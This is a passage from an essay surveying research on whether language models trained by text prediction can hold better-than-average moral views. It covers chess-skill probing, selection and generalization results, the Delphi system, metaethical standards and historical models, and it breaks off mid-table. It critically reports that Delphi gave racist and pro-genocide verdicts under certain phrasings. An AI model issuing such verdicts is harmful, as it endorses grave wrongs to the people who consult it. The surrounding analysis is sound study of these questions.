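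Skill at chess is closer to insight than liking a product is. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, much as Zhang and colleagues did. A classifier that read the network's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 69.3% on an untrained network, so some of the accuracy came from the moves themselves, but training added about 21 percentage points. The network was not given ratings, but estimating the players' skill helped it predict their moves.

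Karvonen then altered the estimate. He averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction representing skill. Adding this direction to the activations during play should make the network predict stronger players' moves, and subtracting it should make the network predict weaker players' moves. The table shows the network's results over 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

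| Starting position | Skill subtracted | Unaltered | Skill added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The network played badly after a random opening, but adding skill more than doubled its win rate, so it must have been capable of better moves than it was making. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like beginners' moves, so the network predicted that the players would keep playing like beginners. His classifier rated 99.4% of these games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. If language models do the same with moral questions, a carelessly written question may get the answer a careless writer would give, even though the model could have given a better one.

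In games from the normal starting position, adding the skill direction made little difference. The average game in the training data was rated about 1690, which Karvonen thinks was already beyond the network's ability. The network could recognise players rated over 2050, but asking it for their moves did not make it play like them. Turning the skill direction up too far produced illegal moves and random characters. A model asked to predict Sutskever's wise person may have the same problem, because it can have a good idea of who is wise without being able to work out what that person would conclude.

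Language models also represent an author's politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models to write statements by 552 American politicians. They then tried to use the models' activations to predict where each politician's voting record fell on a liberal–conservative scale. The best single predictor in each model produced a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.85 with the ranking by voting record.

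That is less impressive than it sounds, because the two parties hardly overlap on this scale. A predictor that had learned only party membership would score between about 0.75 and 0.87, depending on how it ranked members of the same party. The same predictors also ranked news outlets by political slant with no further training, which is a better sign that the models had learned something more general. In Llama 2, the correlation was about 0.80.

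Kim and colleagues made the text more liberal or more conservative by changing these activations, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in a newer Llama model. So the models use this information when generating text. But political leaning is easier to learn from text than moral insight, because newspapers regularly describe politicians as liberal or conservative, while there is no reliable label for writers whose moral views were right.

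### Rare authors save little loss

Training pushes a model to learn whatever lowers its loss, and modelling a rare type of author lowers it only slightly. In the example with 5% reformers, a model that ignores authorship and always gives condemnation of the practice a probability of 14% has an average loss of 0.405 on the verdict. A model that always identified the type of author correctly would have a loss of 0.325, which is 0.08 lower. If only one author in 10,000 were a reformer, the reduction would be about 0.00018, roughly 450 times smaller. It would also apply only to the few words that express a verdict. A network with limited capacity can lower its loss much more by learning spelling, grammar and common facts.

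But these corpora are enormous. If one author in 10,000 is a reformer and reformers write as much as anyone else, they still supply 26 million of talkie's 260 billion tokens, which is the length of a few hundred books. A model can also learn much of what it needs to follow their arguments from other people's writing, since reformers use the same language and appeal to many of the same facts. Rarity is therefore a bigger problem for small models than for large ones. It is most serious when somebody far ahead of their time left only a single pamphlet. A large model might be able to repeat that pamphlet, but it would have very little evidence of how its author would have thought about anything else.

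### Sounding like a reformer

A model could also achieve most of the possible reduction in prediction error without learning how reformers reason. Most of the words in a pamphlet can be predicted from its grammar, subject and tone, and only a few depend on the argument. Suppose one model has learned reformers' favourite phrases and memorized a list of the practices they condemn, including caning, while another has learned the reasoning behind those condemnations. Both would predict a reformer's verdict on caning equally well, and their predictions would differ only for practices that the reformers never wrote about.

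None of the experiments above settles which kind of model training produces. The authors in Andreas's encyclopedia have beliefs but no reasons for them, so a network can imitate them perfectly by storing a list of those beliefs. Karvonen's network is better evidence, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, and the network kept playing sensible moves. So, at least in chess, the network learned something more general than a list of moves through prediction.

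*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors* gives an informal example in which language models are asked how many faces each half of a cube has when you cut it in half. An old Llama model answered three, presumably by halving the cube's six faces, whereas newer models get it right (a straight cut parallel to one face leaves each half with six). However, newer models have also had much more post-training, so the improvement can't all be credited to next-token prediction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted in 2024 that developers now add so many other kinds of training that the abilities of a pure text predictor had become an academic question, but the cap claim is still about those abilities.

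Andreas points out that planning can take an unlimited number of steps, while these networks do a fixed amount of computation for each token. Letting a model write out its intermediate steps partly gets around this limit. But published moral arguments don't always include those steps for a model to learn from. A reformer may change their mind over ten years of visiting schools, then publish only the conclusion and a few pages of reasons.

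### Whose view comes out

Even a model that understood reformers perfectly wouldn't normally answer as one. In the example with 5% reformers, it would condemn the practice 14% of the time when asked without context, and understanding reformers better would only make that figure more accurate. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to foresee his mistakes and makes them when she plays him, although she is less error-prone than he is. The comparison suggests that a model's ordinary answers can understate its ability, but also that someone who asks a good predictor for moral advice may get an accurate imitation of a typical person's errors.

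*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. It credits the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who called this kind of model a "simulator". Simulating a character doesn't commit a model to that character's views, just as writing one doesn't commit a novelist to them. If this account is right, whether an assistant answers like a reformer depends a lot on which character its developers trained it to play.

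Evidence on political opinions is consistent with this. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models in which most of the conversational ones gave left-of-centre answers, but users could steer them to any part of the political spectrum.

Cues that have nothing to do with moral insight can change the character too. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. It had apparently learned to write like someone from the nineteenth century, and such a model might well express that period's opinions on caning too.

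Asking for a wise person's answer is an attempt to choose a better character, and it has had some success on factual questions. Andreas describes a test of questions that people online usually get wrong, in which attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful ones from about 38% to 58%. On moral questions, the result depends on whom the people who wrote the corpus called wise. If they mostly used the word for respectable people who accepted the practice, asking for wisdom makes a reformer's answer less likely. If the phrase "a wise man would say" is half as likely to come from a reformer as from anyone else, a model that predicts this corpus perfectly would condemn the practice 12% of the time after reading the phrase, down from 14%.

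## Can a model reach moral conclusions that none of its authors reached?

Asking a model for a reformer's answer helps only if someone in the corpus held the better view. Sutskever made the bolder claim that a model could answer as someone wiser than any of its authors would. Abreu and colleagues, who simulated authors with scattered errors, also studied two other ways a model can outscore all of its authors. In selection, each author is right about part of the field and writes more about that part. In generalization, the model combines facts that no single author knew all of. Their experiments use invented facts, but both processes have moral counterparts.

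### Authors who write about what they get right

Zhang and colleagues' proof about perfect imitators assumes that every source is equally likely to have written about every question. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption. They write g(i|x) for the probability that a text on question x came from source i, so the imitator's mixture of sources changes with the question:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

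A model that imitates two authors can have a better combined view than either of them. Suppose one is an abolitionist who thinks women unfit to vote, and the other is a suffragist who defends slavery. Tested on both subjects, each scores 50%. If each wrote 90% of the training text on their own cause, the model is right 90% of the time on both subjects even at a temperature of 1, and almost always right near 0.

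Theorem 2.1 states a condition that must hold before a model can beat two sources, a and b:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\bigr] > 0$$

Here r_x(f_a) is source a's expected reward on question x. The first bracket is how much better a is than b on that question, and the second is how much more of the text about it comes from a than from b. Their product is positive when the better source supplies more of the text. The average of this product over the test questions has to be above zero. In the example, the product is 0.8 for both subjects.

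On question x, the imitator answers as *b* in a share g(b|x) of cases and as *a* in the rest, so its lead over *a* is g(b|x) times *b*'s lead over *a*. It beats *a* overall only if the average of this quantity across questions is positive. Likewise, it beats *b* only if the average of g(a|x) times *a*'s lead over *b* is positive. Adding these two conditions gives the theorem.

An imitator can meet the condition and still be right less often than its better author. Suppose one author is right 90% of the time about slavery and 60% about women, while another is right 50% of the time about both. If the better author writes 90% of the text on slavery but only 10% of the text on women, the average is positive (0.12), but the imitator scores 68.5% and the better author scores 75%.

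To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the 54,500 facts of their invented world into 5,000 clusters and made each simulated author knowledgeable about some of them. Each author had only 1% or 10% of all the facts right. A setting called α controlled how closely authors kept to the clusters they knew. At α = 1, an author never wrote about a cluster they had entirely wrong. At α = 0.8, the lowest value tried, they wrote about such a cluster a fifth as often as one they had entirely right. With enough authors, GPT-2 reached near-perfect accuracy whether each had 1% or 10% of the facts right, and it did better the more closely authors kept to what they knew.

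A correct minority's answer is less likely to be the most common one on a yes-or-no moral question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If 10% of authors are right about caning, each of them must write more than nine times as much about it as each of the others to outweigh them. If 1% are right, each must write more than 99 times as much. The requirement is lower when wrong answers differ from one another, as the random false facts in the simulation probably did.

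People probably write more about the questions they judge well in some areas of morality but not in others. Reformers write about a practice far more often than people who have never questioned it. But slaveholders also wrote at length about slavery once abolitionists had challenged them. Lawyers write more than other people about law partly because clients and editors look for people who know the law, and moral writers face no such test. Nobody can tell where people with better moral judgment write more just by measuring how much each side wrote.

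Selection also produces no new answer to any single question. The abolitionist already had the right view of slavery, and anyone who was right about both slavery and women's suffrage already held the combined view. Selection adds more over many questions, because perhaps nobody in a corpus is right about fifty of them. A further difficulty, specific to ethics, is that the arguments for the selected views may conflict. True facts about a single world can't contradict each other, but the abolitionist may argue from scripture and the suffragist from premises that reject it. A model could then have the right verdicts without a set of reasons that supports them all.

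### Combining what no author had combined

Generalization means answering questions that no single source could answer. One test question is which award the screenwriter of "Glyndor Aetheralis" received. One simulated author knows who the screenwriter is and another knows what that person won, but none knows both.

For this experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each author a single cluster of facts and let none of them write anything false. They trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included up to 80,000 two-step statements, each within one author's knowledge, so that the model could learn how to answer two-step questions. Then they tested it on ones that needed facts from two different authors.

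| Method | Right answers to questions no author could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Trained model, answering directly | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Trained model, writing out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so it mostly lacked the ability to combine them. Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to do this. A network can memorize every two-step statement separately, or it can store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Chaining takes less storage if the two-step statements outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the storage the rule needs. With 80,000 statements and 54,500 facts, a learner that prefers the simplest solution should have chained the facts unless the rule needed a lot of storage. The model's accuracy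 of 34% suggests that real training only partly favors the simplest solution.

Writing out the steps helps because it breaks up the problem. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, some author could have answered the remaining question, so the model can select an answer instead of generalizing. The 34% is therefore less important for current assistants, which often write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

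### Extending a principle to people it left out

In a hypothetical corpus, every author who mentions caning schoolchildren accepts it. Many of these authors condemn flogging sailors, because they think it wrong to beat people to keep order when milder means would work. School inspectors also report that schools without a cane keep order just as well. A model could combine the principle against unnecessary beating with the inspectors' reports and conclude that caning is wrong, although no author had thought so.

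This question has the same structure as the screenwriter question, but it is harder in two ways. First, the invented corpus contained no answers to the test questions, while the corpus on caning contains thousands of answers, all of them "acceptable", so a model asked for a one-word answer will probably give that one too. The model is more likely to reach the new conclusion if the authors never discussed the question, or if it reasons before giving a verdict. Even then, there is a second difficulty. Authors who stated the principle may have gone on to exempt schoolboys, and a good predictor will learn that exemption too.

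The other difficulty is that a moral dispute may be about which cases a principle covers, such as whether a principle about "people" includes pupils. The film example leaves no room for that kind of dispute, because if someone wrote the film and won the award, then the film's writer won the award.

Nor does consistency settle the matter. These three statements can't all be true:

- It is wrong to beat people to keep order when milder means would work.
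- Pupils are people, and milder means would work on them.
- It is acceptable to beat pupils to keep order.

Someone who notices the conflict can give up the last statement, but can also give up the first and decide that flogging sailors was acceptable. In 1792, after Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, the philosopher Thomas Taylor answered with an anonymous satire, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He applied the arguments for women's equality to animals, expecting readers to find the conclusions absurd and therefore reject the arguments. Many readers today would accept at least part of those conclusions.

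One reason to extend the principle instead is that other verdicts may depend on it. If it also explains why people may not beat servants and prisoners, then giving it up means changing all of those verdicts, while extending it means changing only one. In a worse society, where most authors approve of beating servants, apprentices and wives as well as pupils, the same consideration favours giving the principle up. The rule that superiors may beat inferiors then fits more of the authors' verdicts, and the objection to flogging sailors looks like an exception. A learner that prefers simple rules might well adopt that rule.

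The reasons people give for the exemption are a better guide. Defenders of caning might say that boys soon forget it, or that no school can manage without it. Memoirs and inspectors' reports can show that these claims are false. If the defenders find a new reason each time an old one fails, those reasons probably weren't why they accepted caning. Schoolmasters also find the cane convenient, which explains their view without making it more likely to be right. Pupils' own accounts matter too, especially if they describe the same pain and humiliation that turned the authors against flogging.

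All of these considerations rely on some moral assumption, such as that a pupil's humiliation matters. Extending a principle can also make things worse. Defenders of empire took the idea that parents may overrule children for their own good and applied it to whole nations. So a model that extends principles also has to judge which differences between groups are relevant, and a corpus contains many good and bad arguments about that.

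It is also hard to tell whether a model has extended a principle or is repeating someone else who did. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this in science. The researchers showed a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the names included, but only 48% with the names disguised, which is about chance. Even with disguised names, it got relativity right every time, because the formula identifies the theory. The test used a small model and only five pairs, but the same doubt applies when a current assistant argues for women's equality from first principles, because its training data contains that argument many times. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a current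 model to forget later ideas doesn't reliably work, which is one reason for training historical models.

### Ancient Greece and the unit distance problem

Adam Mastroianni, who writes the newsletter Experimental History, doubts that a model could go beyond what its sources believed. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes his thought experiment, in which someone in ancient Greece gives a very clever AI all human knowledge and asks how to land on the moon. The AI replies that this is impossible because the moon is a god. Popular Science adds that a language model can at most repeat or synthesize researchers' predictions about a future breakthrough.

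That AI would face two separate obstacles in getting to the moon. The first is that the Greeks lacked the necessary physics and measurements, and reasoning about Greek texts could not have supplied all of them. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) defines a "Past Information Boundary" as part of an argument that language models can't generate scientific data beyond their training distribution. That limit is plausible for data, since a model can't look up a measurement nobody has made, but it would be too strict for conclusions. The two-step questions about awards were designed to lie outside the training distribution, and the model still answered most of them once it wrote out its steps.

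The other obstacle is that most of the AI's sources were wrong, though not all Greeks thought the moon was a god. Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that it was made of earth, so a model trained on Greek text could produce that claim. Some Greeks also dissented about slavery. Aristotle's *Politics* defends slavery but mentions people who held that it was contrary to nature. Those critics didn't need any observations that other Greeks lacked. If moral progress comes largely from thinking harder about familiar facts, it is more like progress in mathematics than like spaceflight.

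In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He found that the number of such pairs in a square grid grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement could have many more. The maximum would be n^{1+o(1)}, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangement has at least n^{1+δ} such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

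Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. A vote among the experts would have confirmed their shared error, but the model reached the opposite conclusion and proved it. So Mastroianni's thought experiment fails as a general account of what language models can output. It fails even if we allow for synthesis, because most of the predictions available to synthesize were wrong.

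The disproof looks a lot like generalization. One can describe Erdős's grid using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems and used known results in number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Another of the nine, Daniel Litt, suggests that people may have missed this because most who worked on the problem didn't know that part of mathematics, or because they were too attached to Erdős's belief.

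According to Thomas Bloom, to find the disproof a human would have had to spend a long time on the conjecture, seriously try to disprove it, think it worth generalizing the grid to other number systems, and know the relevant theory. Few people meet all four conditions. A moral blind spot could persist for similar reasons. People who know what happens in schools may not spend much time thinking about moral principles, and people who do think about moral principles may never ask whether caning is acceptable.

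Gowers tries to estimate how hard the proof was to find by imagining the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hints might be "look for a counterexample" and then "take the best known construction and generalize it". Both are ordinary advice, though the first was more useful than usual because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. Comparable hints in ethics would be to suppose that an accepted practice is wrong, and to take the best principle people already hold and apply it more widely. Gowers was relieved that the result was a counterexample and not a proof requiring a major new idea, but he expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be harder to dismiss.

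### Rewards and checks

The disproof is weaker evidence about next-token prediction than about AI in general. OpenAI calls the system a general-purpose reasoning model, but its announcement doesn't explain how the model was trained. Developers usually train such models by reward as well as by prediction. The model attempts problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A reader's comment in Experimental History disputes the view that language models are just bags of words on these grounds, since machines can discover plenty of things that maximize a reward. The disproof therefore doesn't show whether training the model only to predict text would have been enough.

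Mathematicians could also check the proof. If a model finds a correct proof once in every 100 attempts, someone who can recognize a correct proof can run the model 500 times, with a 99% chance of getting at least one, and discard the failures. If one in every 100 of the model's moral arguments were better than anything in the corpus, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce a better argument too, but no procedure comparable to checking a proof would pick it out from the nearly 500 others, many of them persuasive.

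People can check parts of a moral argument, such as whether the inspectors' reports are accurate and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Those checks don't show whether the principle is right or whether it covers pupils. Mathematicians seldom disagree about the axioms behind a proof like this one, but moral disagreements are often about the premises.

The lack of a check on moral answers affects training as well as use. A correct disproof earns a reward no matter how many experts believe the conjecture, so training by reward can move a model away from a mistaken consensus. For moral answers, developers often rely on ratings from people or other models. Raters who accept caning may mark down a good argument against it, and the reward then pulls the model back towards their view. Raters can also recognize a good argument that they would never have thought of, as some readers of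 reformers' pamphlets did. Their ratings could then lead a model to better views than the raters started with, but only as far as the raters can tell a better argument from one that is merely persuasive.

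## What would count as a better than average moral view?

Zhang and colleagues could tell that their chess model had outplayed the players it learned from by counting its wins. Abreu and colleagues could check every answer against a list of the facts they had invented for their simulated world. Their theorems also assume a score of this kind. Nobody has such a list for ethics, and a result can reverse depending on what researchers use instead.

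If 70 of 100 authors accept caning, a model that imitates them at a temperature near 0 always accepts it. It scores worse than the average author if caning is wrong, and better if caning is acceptable.

### Majority opinion as the answer key

The easiest substitute for an answer key is a record of what people think. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes training a model called Delphi on about 1.7 million crowd-sourced judgments of everyday situations, many of them from Reddit forums and an advice column. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On examples held back from training, it matched the crowd-workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model that was given no examples.

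Part of that score has little to do with ethics. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which Talat and colleagues point out is health advice.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this kind of success with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. If 60 people in 100 think that 6 divided by a half is 3, a system that gives the most common answer will also give 3. It will have predicted correctly what most people say, but the right answer is 12.

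The analogy shows that good prediction doesn't prove good judgment, but a system can have both. To predict the other 40 people's answers to new sums, the system needs some way of doing the division. Likewise, a model that accurately predicts what reformers say may have learned the case against caning, even though this wouldn't raise its score on a test of majority opinion.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and write that existing evaluations look mainly at whether models match human judgments. On such a test, a model can beat the average person only by being more conventional. If 70% of people accept caning, a randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 70% of the time. A model that always accepts caning agrees every time and so scores higher, while a reformer who always rejects it scores zero.

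### Delphi's critics and the reply

The Allen Institute for AI first called Delphi a "moral machine", according to the Carnegie Council. Visitors soon got racist and pro-genocide verdicts from it, and within days the institute added a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues themselves report that Delphi judged torturing a cat okay "if others don't see it" and genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Presumably hardly any of the crowd-workers would have agreed. Jiang and colleagues think harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions sometimes flipped the verdict. So a model trained to imitate ordinary opinion can do far worse than an ordinary person on questions unlike those it learned from.

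Better predictions would fix those errors, but they wouldn't answer the main objection from Talat and colleagues that Delphi's makers presented a description of opinion as moral advice. A survey reports that most respondents think something is wrong, whereas Delphi's output was "It's wrong". Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgment is by nature a prescription, so a system that generates such judgments creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. Talat, Blix and colleagues wrote in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, that the average of people's judgments is "not inherently correct".

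They add that conflicting judgments are normal in a description of public opinion but useless in a guide to conduct, which can't both permit and forbid caning. A crowd-worker can also answer for a judgment, but when a model combines a million of them, nobody is accountable for the result and there is nobody to argue with about it.

Jiang and colleagues reply that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them. For example, the World Values Survey has collected moral views from many countries since 1981, and the social scientists who run it don't claim that the most common answers are right. Moving from "most people think this" to "everyone should do this" takes a further argument. Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer one, and they oppose using Delphi as a source of moral advice. They also point out that philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards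 consistent principles, much as scientists do with inconsistent data, but they concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in that way.

The reply is convincing about what Delphi's makers intended but less so about what they built. Survey results come with percentages and a description of who answered. Delphi's verdict looked the same whether 51% or 99% of the crowd would have agreed, and it didn't indicate that the crowd was mostly educated, white and American.

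Jiang and colleagues also had to take a moral position to find some of Delphi's errors. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, and counted an error whenever Delphi denied a group one of these rights. This happened in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%, so Delphi responded differently to questions about how the world is and how it ought to be. They acknowledge that using the Declaration means overruling some people's opinions, such as support for slavery.

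In a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues accept that a model built only from a crowd's judgments is prone to the crowd's shared prejudices. Their remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought moral theory has to "work from both ends", using principles to correct common opinion and common opinion to correct principles. They built a version of Delphi that also applies ten general rules, such as a rule against killing. It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the original crowd judgments. The lower agreement with the crowd could mean that the rules corrected some of the crowd's mistakes or that they introduced new ones, and a test scored against the crowd's verdicts can't distinguish between the two.

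### What "better" means on different views of morality

Whether principles or anything else should override the average view depends on what makes a moral view right. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whether or not anybody accepts them. If they are right, then as with factual questions, a better than average view of caning is one that is closer to the truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives two reasons to favour this kind of position. First, most people think the abolition of slavery in the United States was progress and not just a change of custom, and progress seems to require a standard that applied both before and after. Second, people may have better reason to believe that the Holocaust was objectively wrong than to believe the premises of any argument against moral truth. If so, they should reject the argument.

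If moral realism is true, the question has an answer, but we can't work out that answer from realism alone. Jiang and colleagues, who take no side, note that a realist might hope to approach the truth by averaging many judgments. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share.

Constructivists ground morality in what people would accept if they reflected well. This view is attractive because it allows a whole society to be wrong by its own standards without requiring moral facts that exist independently of people. Suppose writers in 1900 supported caning but would have rejected it if they had read the school inspectors' reports and thought about it from the pupil's side. A model could then do better than the average writer by getting closer to the views they would have held after reflection. Rawls suggested prompting such reflection by asking what principles people would choose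 if they didn't know their own place in society. A headmaster who didn't know whether he would be the headmaster or the pupil would have a reason to reconsider caning. However, different people may reach different conclusions even after careful reflection, and then there would be a different standard for each of them rather than one for judging the model.

Relativists think, as Kagan explains in *Relativism*, that what a person ought to do depends on the moral code that holds in their society or group at the time, so no single code applies to everyone. The simplest form of relativism makes the cap claim nearly true by definition. If England in 1900 accepted caning, then caning was right in England at the time, and the reformers who opposed it were mistaken. A model could improve on the average author only by knowing the local code better.

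The best argument for relativism starts from disagreement. Societies disagree deeply about some moral questions, and it is hard to believe that more evidence or better reasoning would settle them all. Sometimes neither side seems to have made a mistake. Relativists can also account for reformers better than the simple version of relativism suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what people think their moral code requires from what its fundamental standards imply. Before the Civil War, American abolitionists could appeal to values that other Americans already held, so they could be right by their own society's standards. The philosopher David Wong thinks morality exists to help people cooperate and flourish, and that human nature therefore rules out some moral codes but still allows more than one true morality.

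So a careful relativist can make sense of a better than average view, at least within one society. But it isn't obvious which society a language model belongs to. A person may belong to a religion and a nation whose moral codes conflict on abortion, and a corpus from the web mixes the writing of thousands of groups. The average view in that corpus may not match any group's moral code, in which case a relativist has no reason to defer to it.

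Some philosophers, called error theorists, think all moral judgments are false. If they are right, no author or model makes any true moral judgments, so the cap claim is true but not very interesting.

### Experts, coherence and hindsight

Testing a model now requires a working measure that doesn't depend on settling these disputes. One option is to ask experts, and Kilov and colleagues include professional philosophers among their comparisons. Philosophers know the standard objections to an argument and are trained to notice its hidden assumptions. But moral philosophers earn their reputations largely by arguing well, and they have no record comparable to the game results that determine a chess player's rating.

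Immanuel Kant, one of the most admired moral philosophers, wrote in 1797 that a child born outside marriage had slipped into the state like contraband, so the state could ignore its killing. If we scored moral views by how closely they matched Kant's, an ordinary parent who found this claim monstrous would get a lower score for it.

Another option is to check how well someone's moral views fit together, usually by reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. A headmaster who relies on the cane to keep order fails the last condition when he judges whether caning is wrong. People then look for principles that explain their considered judgments, and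 when the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure until they agree. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology.

Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added a check against circular reasoning. Suppose a schoolmaster defends caning with a theory that boys learn only through pain. If he believes the theory only because he is sure caning is right, the theory gives caning no extra support. A reader can apply the same check to a model's argument.

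A person can follow the method and still end up with terrible views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be able, willing and well placed to judge correctly, yet be confidently and grossly wrong. Rawls made such errors harder to correct by allowing people to discard judgments they feel unsure about. In the entry's example, someone with far-right commitments also feels, without much confidence, that equality and liberty matter. Discarding those unsure judgments would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. Sampling a model at a low temperature similarly makes minority views in its corpus less likely to appear in its output.

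Base models raise a further problem because they have no single set of considered judgments to start from. The same model might produce one consistent position when it writes as the headmaster and another when it writes as the reformer.

Hindsight is the third measure. People today have no stake in whether Victorian schools used the cane, have read what former pupils wrote about it, and know that schools without it didn't collapse. These are good reasons to trust a later generation's verdict over that of the people involved.

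But later generations can also have worse moral views. In 1880 no American state had a law for sterilising people against their will. By 1927 many did, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. People in 1927 would have rated a writer of 1880 lower for thinking such laws wrong. We can say that 1927 was the wrong generation to ask, but only because we disagree with it, which makes our own opinion the standard. A relativist would add that a later society has a different moral code, so its verdict on an earlier one has no special authority. And for current disputes, later generations haven't reached a verdict yet.

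We can be more confident in a moral view that does well on all three measures than in one that does well on only one. The measures aren't fully independent, though, because today's philosophers, careful reasoners and historians mostly grew up with the same moral assumptions.

### Recognising moral insight in text

Even with a perfect standard for judging moral views, prompting a model to answer like the best authors in its training data would work only if the model could tell who they are. The selection theorem doesn't cover this requirement, because it concerns how much the better authors write about a question.

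Moral insight is harder to recognize in writing than chess skill is in a player's moves, because reformers and cranks have a lot in common. Both reject what most people think, write with great conviction, and complain that respectable opinion ignores them. Sometimes one person is both, as Alfred Russel Wallace was. Wallace, who worked out the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, supported votes for women and opposed eugenics, but he also campaigned against smallpox vaccination and believed that the living could communicate with the dead. A model that learned to rely on his views about women's suffrage would have been wrong to rely on his views about vaccines.

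Some signs help in judging an author's moral views. Cranks often get checkable facts wrong, and a model can learn to notice that. Authors also earn some trust by answering the strongest objections or accepting a conclusion that goes against their own interests. A slaveholder who frees the people he owns gives better evidence of sincerity than one who writes an essay on liberty. But these signs are mostly evidence of honesty and care, and an honest, careful writer can still start from a bad premise. Some defenders of slavery were learned and polished, while some of its opponents wrote badly and got details wrong.

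The historical record makes dissent look wiser than it was. Suppose an age has 100 dissenting movements, and 20 of them eventually win. Because people want to read about the origins of what they now believe, publishers and libraries preserve the writings of 18 of the winners but only 8 of the 80 losers. Of the movements whose writings survive, 69% (18 of 26) won, compared with 20% of all the movements. A model trained on the surviving texts could learn to trust dissenters too much. It would also learn to associate insight with winning, although movements can win without being right.

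A modern corpus contains rough labels for better than average moral views. Biographies and textbooks call the abolitionists courageous and far-sighted, so a model trained on them can connect those words with the abolitionists' arguments. If asked for the view of a person ahead of their time, it has plenty of examples to draw on. But historians mostly wrote those descriptions after the disputes were over, and in 1830 many newspapers called the same people fanatics.

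## What moral views do models trained only on old texts express?

A model whose training text stopped in 1830 would have learned from those newspapers but not from the biographies. Researchers have recently built several such historical models, each trained only on text written before a chosen date. They can test the cap claim in a way that current models can't. When a current assistant condemns slavery, it may be repeating what almost everyone has written since abolition. When a historical model condemns something its period accepted, it can't have copied that judgment from later generations unless their writing leaked into its training text.

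We can also compare the model's answers with what people came to think later. Later opinion is a good standard only if moral views tend to improve, and *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) treats it as an open question whether they do or just drift at random.

If a historical model condemns caning, it may be repeating a minority view from its corpus, or it may have reached a conclusion that no author in the corpus expressed. Mastroianni's thought experiment about the ancient Greek AI suggests that a model couldn't reach such a conclusion. Searching the corpus would help to show which happened. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, released their training text along with their model, so other researchers can run this search.

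### Three historical models

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Date of the latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
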